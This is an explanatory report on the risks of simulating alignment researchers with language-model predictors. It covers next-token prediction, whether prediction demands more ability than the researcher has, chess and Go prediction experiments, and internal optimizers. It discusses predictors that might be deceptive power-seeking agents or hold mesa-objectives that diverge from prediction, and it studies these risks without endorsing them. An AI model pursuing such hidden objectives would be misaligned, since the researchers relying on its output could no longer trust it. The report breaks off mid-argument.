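# Simulating alignment researchers with a predictor more capable than they are: the risks

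## The proposal to simulate alignment researchers

AI alignment research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their developers intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it looks like ordinary experimental science, in which researchers train models, measure their behaviour and compare methods. Some of it is conceptual and closer to philosophy, and the main way to check those results is for other people to think about them. Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He also gives the usual reason for wanting AI systems to take over the work, which is that making very capable AI safe may require a great deal of research in a short time, and human researchers are few and slow.

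In *Alignment MVP* (2022), the AI researcher Jan Leike described the modest goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research. He argued that the system need not be smarter than the best human experts. One way to build such a system is to simulate human alignment researchers, rather than ask an AI assistant to do research as itself. Developers train a model on what alignment researchers have written, give it the heading of a paper that nobody has written yet, and read the text it generates.

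The idea has circulated in several forms. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes collecting everything a person has written, fine-tuning the best available language model on it (that is, continuing the model's training on this narrower material), and repeating this whenever a better model comes out. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, and the post suggests fairly modest uses, such as criticising a research plan or summarising recent papers. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, is more ambitious. It suggests putting a group of willing people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what they see, learning the pattern that connects the two, and then running very many fast copies, perhaps enough to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger,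 Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is the longest treatment, and its standard example of how to use a powerful language model safely is predicting humans doing AI safety research.

### How a language model writes a paper

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose that its training data contain a researcher's sentence, "The proof fails because the agent can change its own reward." The network receives the first five words and computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

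P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the network gives "agent" a probability of 0.20. Training then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly so that it would give the token that did come next a higher probability. These adjustments reduce the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability of that token. The loss is 1.61 when P is 0.20 and 1.20 when P is 0.30. The same step repeats over trillions of tokens. A *predictor* is a model produced by this kind of training, which rewards high probability for whatever comes next in the data. A *forward pass* is one run of the network, from the input text to the probabilities for a single next token.

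To write text, the system runs the same network in a loop. It draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023). *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) still describes this loop as typical, with a special end token to stop it. A paper of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 forward passes. *Heads or Tails* (2025) formalizes the process as a probability distribution over the next token and a sampling function that takes this distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Once the random numbers are fixed, the prompt determines the whole text. The draw only picks among options, so any insight or error in a simulated paper must come from the forward passes and the text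 they have already produced.

An *imitator* is a predictor whose outputs people sample and use as if the person it predicts, the *target researcher*, had produced them. The same network may serve as a predictor or an imitator, depending on how people use it.

Users steer the loop towards a particular person or paper by *conditioning* the predictor, which means giving it some text or other evidence and having it predict what goes with it. The model supplies P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ), and the user chooses the words to the right of the bar. Prompting is the most common way to do this, though Hubinger and colleagues (2023) also count fine-tuning. They tried prompting a version of GPT-3.5, set to always choose the most likely token. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model's output opened with regret that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical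 Report" at the front (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group), the output opened by describing the report as a full solution. The new heading had changed which kind of document was most likely to follow. The example illustrates conditioning, although neither text contained any actual research, the model is several generations old, and its fine-tuning on human feedback makes the result harder to interpret.

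### The case for imitation

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, ranks simulating alignment researchers as the best of what he calls "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He argues that simulated researchers would do no worse than the real ones would have done, and might do better because a computer can run them faster than real time. He also argues that human mimicry is a simple training objective, and that a model that achieves it is about as well aligned as the people it copies. Those people may have faults, he reasons, but the field was going to depend on them anyway.

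If models with human or superhuman general intelligence arrived next month and nobody could delay their release, Wentworth would have whoever writes the prompts ask for future alignment research, starting with research from the near future and reading each output before asking for more. He does not expect this to work, but he thinks no better plan would be available. Most of his post is about the limits of mimicry, especially when the research requested is from far in the future.

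The claim that simulated researchers would do no worse assumes that the copies are faithful. A model that reproduced a researcher's prose without her judgement could do much worse, and there is little data from which to learn that judgement. Carlsmith lists scarce data among the reasons why attempts to automate alignment research could fail, since the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. *Just Imitate Humans?* avoids this difficulty by assuming unlimited computation and a set of candidate policies that includes the true one, but it acknowledges that a real system would have to approximate.

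More importantly for this report, Wentworth also explicitly assumes throughout his post that someone has dealt with inner alignment, roughly the problem of whether a trained model pursues what its training rewarded. His argument therefore covers what an accurate imitation would be worth but leaves open what kind of machine would do the imitating.

### Uploads and predictors

Wentworth distinguishes two meanings of "simulate." In the ideal version, a computer copies the workings of the researcher's brain and runs them (a *mind upload*, or whole brain emulation) in a stable setting where she can work undisturbed for a long time. In the version people usually have in mind, a machine learning system predicts research outputs. Wentworth considers the two radically different even with inner alignment set aside, mainly because the simulated researcher would find herself in a different world in each.

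Uploads and predictors also differ in how they produce text. An upload produces a sentence through the researcher's own reasoning, so if she is honest and careful, a good upload is too, for the same reasons she is. A predictor offers no such guarantee, because its loss depends only on the probabilities it assigns, not on how it arrives at them. Carlsmith similarly says that techniques such as brain emulation might bring human-like values by default, whereas building an AI researcher plausibly requires some success in giving an AI such values.

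A language model can produce the same text as a person by a very different process. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a game of twenty questions in which the model is asked to think of an object. A human player would choose one, perhaps a teapot, and answer accordingly. The model need not choose one, because it can generate each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to produce the final reveal again, it sometimes names a different object that also fits all the answers. The transcript reads as if the model had chosen an object at the start, even though it hadn't. Shanahan and colleagues point out that having the model first write down an object on a hidden scratchpad would fix this. The equivalent problem in a simulated paper would be a claim that the author had tried two other approaches and found them inadequate, when those trials never took place.

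Since 2025, psychologists have been arguing over a related case, a language model called Centaur. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned it on human choices to predict how people behave in psychological experiments, using more than 10 million trials from about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, it predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, yet it lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways when the set-up is changed in simple ways. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues tested the model and found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from a person's. The critics' examples, reported by O'Grady (2025) in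 a news article for *Science*, are that Centaur recalls too many digits and responds faster than any human could. Pirolli (2025) writes in *Not Even Wrong* that the model leads towards a unified account of "behavior sans cognition".

Critics object that Centaur does not explain the mind, but a model can fail to do that without being dangerous. Choices in a laboratory task are also very different from research papers. The dispute is relevant to simulating researchers because Centaur predicts human behaviour very well, while the evidence suggests that it works differently from a human mind. Its workings need not be more sophisticated than a person's. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* covers a later study that attributes Centaur's success to memorised patterns.

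A reader of *Project MIRI as a Service* proposed testing each digital replica against its original, to see how far their answers differ and how good a substitute the researcher judges it to be. This is a sensible check on what Carlsmith calls the output, as opposed to the process that produced it, but it would not settle the matter, because people rarely judge research by its output alone. They often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do good work and is not gaming the evaluation, and Carlsmith observes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. The simulation proposal relies instead on evidence about the target researcher, who is trustworthy and whose name is on the prompt. If the machinery that produced the output is not hers, it is unclear whether readers can trust the output because they can trust her.

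### Outer alignment, inner alignment and internal optimizers

One possible answer is that there is nothing in the simulator itself to distrust. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the network together with the sampling loop, from the characters it plays. They argue that the simulator has no agency or agenda of its own, even though the characters can appear to have beliefs and goals. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) are less sure. They list several things a capable language model might be doing internally, from applying a loose collection of heuristics, to using a predictive model of the world, to acting as a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They think training on prediction is relatively unlikely to produce the deceptive agent, but that this still needs to be established.

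Behaviour alone cannot show which of these descriptions is right, because whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. The training procedure of a neural network is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that lower the loss, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. The trained network may sometimes run a search itself, in which case the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below".

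*Internal optimizer* is a plainer name for the same idea, a part of a trained model that searches over options and picks those that score well on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) apply their own term to the whole network and warn readers against imagining a separate agent inside it. The warning also applies to the plainer name, since an internal optimizer is a kind of computation and may make up much or little of what the network does.

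Once a network performs its own search, there are two objectives to distinguish. Programmers choose the base objective, which is used to score the network during training. The network uses the mesa-objective to score options in its own search. Nobody chooses this objective directly; training arrives at one that performed well on the training data. *Outer alignment* is the match between the base objective and what the programmers want. *Inner alignment* is the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The 2019 paper illustrates a failure of inner alignment with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training record would be the same in both cases. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent that learned to seek red things will navigate skillfully to those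 objects instead of the doors.

The programmers want research as sound and honest as the target researcher's, and the base objective is a low prediction loss on text like hers. Outer alignment concerns whether a model that only predicted her text accurately would be good to have. Wentworth's point about mimicry is an answer to this question. Inner alignment concerns what the network searches for, if it searches at all. It might search for the most likely next token, or for something that coincided with that token throughout training, as red coincided with doors, but differs from it when the model has to continue from a heading no human has ever written under.

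This worry is about as old as the proposal. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, one participant said that imitating humans seems especially likely to produce mesa-optimization. Another agreed but saw no harm in it, because humans are themselves weak, lazy and cautious optimizers, and a good imitation should be too.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) use "outer alignment" for the difficulties that remain once a model is a pure predictor, and "inner alignment" for the difficulty of training a model to be one. They acknowledge in a footnote that this departs from earlier usage. The rest of this report uses both terms in their 2019 senses.

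There are reasons to doubt the researchers as well as the predictor. A participant in the 2019 discussion pointed out that people may act badly in extreme or unusual circumstances. An exact imitation would share this fault. Carlsmith notes that humans disagree about which existing alignment research is good. The analysis below assumes that the target researcher is trustworthy and examines the predictor.

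## Whether predicting a researcher takes more ability than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that human ability sets no ceiling on a model that learns only to reproduce what people wrote. GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models. Part of the appeal of simulating researchers is that such a model might become as capable as the people it learns from but seems to have no reason to become more capable. If Yudkowsky is right, a very good imitation of a trustworthy researcher may come from a model with abilities that the researcher lacks.

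### The argument against a ceiling

Yudkowsky starts from the point that training rewards a model only for predicting the token that actually came next, not a different one that would have looked just as natural. A person who has to make up nonsense words can say anything and it will be human output, but the predictor has to anticipate the particular word she chose.

He then points out that much of the text on the internet comes from processes that are easier to run than to predict. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives a number and then the two primes that multiply to give it. Someone can write such a line by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a predictor that sees the number first has to factor it. He gives a similar example with hash functions, which cryptographers design to turn a text into a short code that is hard to reverse. Anyone can compute the code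 from the text, but a predictor that sees the code first has to reverse it to predict the text. Ordinary documents can also be harder to predict than to write, since the results section of a scientific paper reports how an experiment came out, and a news story may report something that no human could have foreseen.

A person makes mistakes without effort, but predicting which ones she will make requires knowing her very well. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself. The network must also predict, one forward pass at a time, text that people spent hours or days writing. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* distinguishes a single forward pass, which does a fixed amount of computation, from the sampling loop, which can carry out very long computations by writing down intermediate steps. The training loss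 scores individual passes, on text whose writers usually left out their intermediate steps.

Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the person it predicts. He also makes the stronger claims that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" and that it would be surprising if models that learned to do it thought the way humans do.

### A product before its factors

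Suppose a web page lists products of two-digit primes, each followed by its factors, smaller first, and each number is a single token. One line reads "3127, 53, 59". The person who wrote the line picked two primes and multiplied them. The network reads 3127 and has to assign probabilities to the next number.

There are 21 two-digit primes. A network that cannot factor and guesses evenly among them gives 53 a probability of 1/21, so its loss on that token is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits (3.04 with the natural logarithm used earlier). A network that can factor gives 53 a probability of 1, so its loss is 0. Once 53 has appeared, finding the second factor takes only division.

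A network that cannot fully factor 3127 can still reduce its prediction loss by narrowing down the possible factors. The smaller factor cannot exceed the square root of 3127, about 55.9. The larger factor is at most 97, so the smaller must be at least 3127/97, about 32.2. The only primes in that range are 37, 41, 43, 47 and 53, and giving these five equal probability results in a loss of 2.3 bits. Training can therefore push a network in stages towards factoring small numbers. There is no known practical way to factor the product of two primes of several hundred digits on ordinary computers, and Yudkowsky accepts that GPT will not learn to predict primes of any significant size.

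The general formula splits the average loss into two parts. Let *p* be the true distribution of the next token given the text so far, and *q* the distribution that the network produces. Then

E[−log₂ *q*(*x*)] = H(*p*) + D_KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

where the average is over tokens *x* drawn from *p*. The entropy, H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)], is the extra loss from using *q* in place of *p*, and it reaches zero only when the two match. In the example, 3127 determines its factors, so the entropy is zero and all 4.4 bits are divergence. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which of two colleagues to thank first, the entropy is one bit and no amount of ability removes it. Training rewards every reduction in the divergence until none is left,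 and the formula contains no term for the ability of the person who wrote the text.

### Doing, passing and predicting

"Simulating a researcher" can mean three tasks. The first is to produce research results as good as hers. The second is to write text that a knowledgeable reader would accept as hers. The third is to predict her text with the lowest possible loss, which means giving the right probability to every token she wrote, using only the tokens before it.

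A researcher can, by definition, do her own research, but she could not predict the text of her own papers with the lowest possible loss, so that prediction takes more ability than she has. Given half of a colleague's paper, or half of one she will write in ten years, she could not assign correct probabilities to the rest. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) explains why good writers can be poor predictors. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a model has to account for all the plausible ones and must spend capacity on features of the text that don't affect whether a human finds it coherent.

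Passing for the researcher is less clear-cut. Yudkowsky contrasts GPTs with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. A generator that has to produce a convincing line of the list can pick its own primes and multiply them, so he considers its task much easier than prediction. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied under Yudkowsky's post that completing a given text so that it looks human is even harder than predicting the next token. The factoring example suggests why. Given 3127, a predictor can limit its loss by spreading its probability over several primes, but a completion must give one pair, and a reader who multiplies them will notice if they are wrong. Passing for the researcher is therefore easy only when the system also chooses how the text begins, whereas in the simulation proposal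 the user chooses this by writing the heading.

### When the result comes before the derivation

Research papers usually open with an abstract that states the result. The researcher spent months finding that result and may have written the abstract last, but the network has to predict the abstract first. To predict the sentence that begins "We find that", it would have to work out the result from a title and perhaps a line of background. The abstract comes before the derivation that produced the result, much as a text might give the product 3127 before its factors, 53 and 59.

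In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi argued that a predictor could not become more capable than the process it predicts if every text listed events in causal order. But texts often give outcomes before the events that led to them. In his most extreme example, a text lists the output of a logic circuit before the inputs. A perfect predictor of such texts could find inputs that produce any desired output, which would let it solve a hard class of search problems known as NP. Shlomi expects the limits of training methods and network architectures, not the loss function, to prevent any real GPT from doing this.

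A system that generates text might avoid the hard inverse problem by fixing the hidden facts before it writes. It could choose 53 and 59 on a hidden scratchpad, multiply them, and only then print "3127, 53, 59". The rules of probability guarantee that

P(factors) × P(product | factors) = P(product) × P(factors | product)

so both orders of work produce the same lines with the same frequencies. Working from the left-hand side takes multiplication, and working from the right-hand side takes factoring. The scratchpad that Shanahan and colleagues suggest for twenty questions works in this way. A simulated researcher could likewise do the work first and then write the abstract, as real ones do.

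This method fails when someone else supplies the opening. If a user gives the system 3127, it can draw pairs of different primes at random until the product matches. This takes 210 attempts on average with two-digit primes, but would effectively never finish with very large ones. The heading of an unwritten paper is also this kind of opening. If the heading is for a paper that fully solves the alignment problem, the hidden fact is the solution, which is hard to find.

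A scratchpad also leaves ordinary training unchanged. Training on published papers scores the network on tokens in the order they appear, so it still rewards any ability to guess results early. To remove that reward, developers would have to change the data, for example by moving every abstract to the end.

### How far training goes

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, published a long critical comment the day after the post appeared. He agrees that predicting internet text does not cap a model at human intelligence, but he rejects the comparison between how hard that task is and how hard it is to be human. He argues that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will register, and that this task is as hard as any if there is no limit on how well it must be done. He gives the example of a friend who worked on the data analysis that led to the discovery of the Higgs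 boson, which required a brain to model the combined output of a very large number of particle collisions.

Kulveit thinks the two tasks can be compared only after fixing a level of performance for each. Humans cannot predict internet text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 could not process the signals from a human retina well enough to live as a typical human. Neither fact shows which is more intelligent, just as storing a random 50,000-digit number does not make a phone smarter than its owner.

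He puts more weight on limited resources. A real network has finite computation for reducing its loss, so the behavior of a perfect predictor is a poor guide to what it will do. He notes that an observer would learn very little about people from the fact that they would like to predict lottery numbers. He divides a person's errors into systematic ones, which a predictor can often anticipate most simply by copying the process that causes them, and random ones, which are not worth the effort of predicting. In practice, a limited network will treat some of the loss that better prediction could remove as if it were irreducible.

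Christiano's replies support this. He agrees that GPTs are best thought of as predictors and expects them to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the games is easy. He thinks matching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task.

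Yudkowsky replied that he had been responding to people who believe a model trained on human text cannot learn abilities that humans lack. He agreed that neither task is harder than the other in general, and said he had not meant to claim otherwise. Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* still disagreed about whether his wording supports this narrower reading. One of them added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. It still matters for the simulation proposal, which needs a model that predicts what people write as faithfully as possible.

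The narrower reading still holds after Kulveit's criticism. Training to predict human text keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but this does not show how far a given training run will go or what kind of thinking will result. Kulveit expects that limits on data and computation can lead a network to think as a person would or to predict people in a highly non-human way. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a small example of an unfamiliar method. Anthropic's researchers studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that the network represents the position in the line as a point on a spiral curve in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating such curves. The post adds that human brain cells may track location by similarly strange methods, so a strange mechanism is not in itself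 a sign of greater ability.

### People and language models guessing the next token

Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on the task language models are trained on. In their first experiment, 60 participants read random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed each next token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model even then, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%.

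Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the likeliest one, so a second experiment estimated people's probabilities. Because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, the researchers showed 54 participants a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The participants' average loss, estimated from 1,640 such comparisons, was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This estimate is rough because participants could choose among only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring hard to understand, and people are often poorly calibrated. Unfamiliar tokens may also have lowered people's scores in the earlier guessing game, where the gap between people and models narrowed considerably when the analysis kept only whole words.

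These models are now several generations old, but they show that a system can predict text better than people without being better at reasoning. GPT-Neo-125M, for example, could not do a researcher's job. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the models' lead may reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that good next-token predictors may still be poor at planning. Kulveit similarly calls GPT-4 superhuman in width, because it models the writing of all humanity. He suspects that humanity as a whole would predict significantly better than GPT-4 if each person studied and predicted one other person.

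The measurements also show how little a hard inference can reduce a network's loss. GPT-J, a 2021 model that Shlegeris and colleagues tested for comparison, had a loss of about 3.6 bits per token on a varied collection of text. At that rate, the loss on a paper of 10,000 tokens is around 36,000 bits. If the abstract reports which of eight equally plausible methods worked best, a network that works out the answer in advance reduces its loss by 3 bits, less than a hundredth of one percent of the total. It gets this reduction only once, because it can then read the answer in the text. A large training run can learn from such small gains, but for a long time easier gains will remain in grammar, style and common facts.

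### Predicting human moves in chess and Go

Board games let researchers study one ability, search, almost in isolation. A chess engine examines possible sequences of moves to find a strong move, and researchers can add such a search to a model of human play to see whether its predictions improve. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a GPT trained only on human chess games. He wrote that it would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the world champion Magnus Carlsen, but that the chess engine Stockfish would still crush it, because the model would be learning how humans play.

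Early results suggested that search was unnecessary for predicting human chess moves, or even harmful. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that each predict the moves of players in one range of ratings. The best network predicted just over 52% of moves correctly. Adding a small tree search of ten rollouts, or trial explorations, tended to make predictions worse.

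Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the effect depends on how closely the search stays to human habits. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of future positions one path at a time. In each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*s*,*a*) + *c* · τ(*s*,*a*) · √(Σ N(*s*,*b*)) / (N(*s*,*a*) + 1)

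Here Q is the estimated outcome of the move, τ is the probability that the human-trained network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried a move, and the sum runs over all moves *b*. A larger constant *c* keeps the search closer to what a human would probably play and gives less weight to estimated outcomes. With 50 explorations per move, the percentages of human moves predicted correctly were as follows.

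| Players | Network alone | Best setting with search | Loosest setting (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

In chess, the benefit of search grew with the strength of the players, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more deeply. Jacob and colleagues also note that the Maia network for players rated 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them. This suggests that search improved prediction by adding planning that the players did but the network lacked. Search that departed too far from human habits made prediction worse.

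Later systems complicate this. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presented Allie, which searches for longer in positions where it predicts that a human would think for longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 points on average. Search helped much less with predicting individual moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allie predicts 55.7% of moves correctly without search and 55.9% with it. Its own model, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% on the same 884,049 positions with no search and fewer than a quarter of the parameters, so a better network improved accuracy more than search did. Maia-3 has no separate program exploring future moves, but the network may still look ahead internally. *Chessformer* cites earlier evidence that another chess network learned to do so.

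The clearest evidence that search helps predict human moves comes from the strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) used Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities, then trained a small network to adjust those probabilities using the evaluations. In blitz games, which allow each player only a few minutes, this reduced the prediction loss by about 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 18% above 3000. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained smaller versions on identical data with and without the engine's evaluations. The evaluations accounted for reductions of 2.3%, 5.1% and 9.6% in the same three groups. The largest reduction, 41%, came where Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake and the human played the engine's choice instead. Where the human did not play the engine's choice, the evaluations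 made the predictions slightly worse.

Although Stockfish is far stronger than any human, most of the evidence suggests that predicting experts doesn't take more search than the experts do themselves. Between 2800 and 3000, deeper search by Stockfish left the improvement unchanged, and a second engine with a much smaller search budget did just as well. Above 3000, deeper search added 1.9 percentage points and Stockfish did better than the second engine, so some extra strength seems to help there. In Go, search made almost no difference to predicting amateurs but reduced the loss for professionals by about 2%. The reduction was similar for games from 2014–15, before players could study with superhuman programs, and from 2025, which suggests that the professionals were calculating and had not simply memorised computer moves.

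*Matilda* is a preprint by a single author, and the group rated above 3000 contains only 105 players. Most positions from players below 2800 had no engine evaluations, so the small gains there don't show whether search helps. Cheating is also a concern, because a player who secretly uses an engine is easy to predict with an engine. Carlson removed computer accounts and known cheaters, which together made up at least three quarters of the raw data above 3000, but some may have gone undetected.

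A target researcher is more like the players rated above 3000 than the amateurs, because she is an expert, her conclusions depend on long chains of reasoning, and the predictor has few people like her to learn from. The chess results suggest that a good predictor of her work would need to reproduce much of that reasoning but would gain less from going beyond it. An outside engine did the searching in Carlson's system, whereas a language model would have to develop that ability in its own weights, possibly as an internal optimizer. Chess also leaves out the hardest part of Yudkowsky's argument. An abstract gives a paper's result before the work behind it, and a game record has no equivalent, because players choose each move from a position in full view.

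## Whether the model imitates an optimizer or optimizes in order to imitate

A research paper leaves out most of the thinking behind it, just as a game record lists the moves a player made but not the lines she calculated and rejected. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects efforts to align powerful AI to fail, Yudkowsky uses this gap to argue against building such AI by imitation. He argues in point 32 that words trace only the surface of human thought, and that no model can learn the rest by copying because no dataset can contain it. He concludes that it is hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely on human text, unless the system becomes powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". By then, in his view, it no longer really works as an imitation of human thought.

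A model simulating a researcher may learn only what shows in her papers, in which case its research will be weak. Or it may use the papers to infer the thinking they leave out, in which case some process inside the network is drawing conclusions about her. The proposal was to copy her thinking, which neither outcome does.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called the point fairly plausible but not at all obvious. He thought five years of progress in language modelling had brought the odds to about 50-50 that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world. He noted that developers also have many options between copying individual steps of reasoning and training only on final outcomes. He also found it plausible that AI systems would learn much of how to think by predicting people, because the feedback comes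 so quickly, even if language reveals very little of human thought.

Elsewhere in the same post Christiano accepts something close to Yudkowsky's exception. Suppose an AI learns from examples of what a person would do if he were trying to be nice. Christiano expects that it would be more likely to imitate the physical process behind the examples than to learn a general habit of niceness. Real examples contain mistakes, and training favours a model that predicts the mistakes too. One commenter agreed with almost everything else in the post but wanted to know how the AI was trained before accepting this, and expected to stay uncertain even then.

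### Upstream and downstream

In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that point 32 was about safety, meaning that imitation might well produce a powerful system but would not make it safe. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that developers can definitely train powerful systems on human thoughts, and that in the limit they get a powerful mesa-optimizer that figures out how to imitate people. He dropped the claim that imitation cannot produce much ability but kept his claim about where that ability would come from.

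Christiano answered that the order of events is what matters, particularly whether a misaligned internal optimizer arrives before or after superhuman behaviour. He distinguished optimization that is downstream of imitation, where a system optimizes because it is imitating someone who does, from optimization that is upstream, where the system imitates because of its own optimization. He added that most real outcomes will be messier than these extremes.

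Suppose the target researcher is looking for a counterexample to a conjecture. In her notes, she tries one candidate, explains why it fails and moves on to the next. A model that continues the notes in the same way carries out a real search, which may succeed. This is *imitated optimization*, because the model writes out a search for a counterexample only because she would have searched for one. Now suppose a heading introduces a counterexample and the model has to name it in the first sentence. The network might run through candidates internally and settle on the one she would most probably have found. This is *imitating optimization*, a search inside the forward passes that is used to predict what she would write.

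Evidence that the researcher is honest and careful is relevant to the search in the notes, because a faithful copy of her reasoning has her aims. It is not relevant to the model's internal search, whose aim came from training and might, in the worst case, be something other than prediction.

One participant thought it obvious that an optimizer must come before superhuman behaviour, because such behaviour requires optimization. Another replied that a fast imitation of subhuman behaviour is already superhuman, as is an imitation of people with augmented abilities. The first participant doubted that running a narrow system faster would lead to general intelligence. That doubt is fair, but a simulated researcher would not be narrow. A thousand copies of her working at a hundred times her speed could produce far more than she does, even if no copy had an idea she couldn't have had herself. High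 output alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has begun to optimize in order to imitate.

### Christiano's test

Christiano thought that the language models of 2022 strongly appeared to be imitating optimizers. His evidence was his observation that it was much easier to get a model to solve a hard problem by having it imitate a person solving the problem than by setting up a text in which predicting what a person wrote required the solution.

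The number 3127 from the earlier factoring example can illustrate both cases. In one text, a student has ruled out the small primes and is writing down his trial divisions. The model continues his working by writing that 37, 41, 43 and 47 do not divide 3127, but 53 does. The other text only lists products with their factors, so the model has to write 53 immediately after 3127. If it succeeds with the student's working and fails with the list, its ability to search comes from imitating someone who searches.

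Carlson's chess experiments, described above, are a small example of prediction that depends on solving a hard problem. Training on human moves rewarded the predictor for finding tactics by itself, but an engine's evaluations still improved its predictions, so it had not found all of them. This agrees with Christiano's observation, although the network was small and chess is very different from research.

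He did not claim the situation would last. He treated each stronger model that still fits the pattern as weak evidence that the change will come later than expected. He also saw weak evidence in human evolution, where the difference between chimpanzees and people is closely tied to language. Mostly he argued that 50% was a reasonable starting point and that Yudkowsky needed to give an argument for going higher.

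The test has two weaknesses. It measures which kind of optimization is easier to bring out, so it could miss an internal search that slightly improves the network's predictions but that no prompt brings out clearly. It also assumes that the model learned to reason in writing by predicting people who do. Developers have since rewarded models for correct answers, so a model may reason well in writing because that earned reward. Its success with the student's trial divisions would then be much weaker evidence of what prediction had taught it.

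### Kosoy's argument from simplicity

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, gave an argument for expecting a change. She warned that she had worked out some of the ideas only that day.

She assumes that an imitator works by something like Bayesian inference with a preference for simple hypotheses, and thinks that this is true of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Let *L*(*h*) be the number of bits it takes to write down a hypothesis *h* about where the text comes from, and let ℓ(*h*) be the total loss in bits when *h* predicts the training text. If each hypothesis starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−*L*(*h*)), Bayes' rule gives

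P(*h* | text) ∝ 2^(−(*L*(*h*) + ℓ(*h*)))

A bit of description therefore counts against a hypothesis exactly as much as a bit of prediction loss. Kosoy also assumes a limit on computation, which may rule out slow hypotheses altogether or only penalize them.

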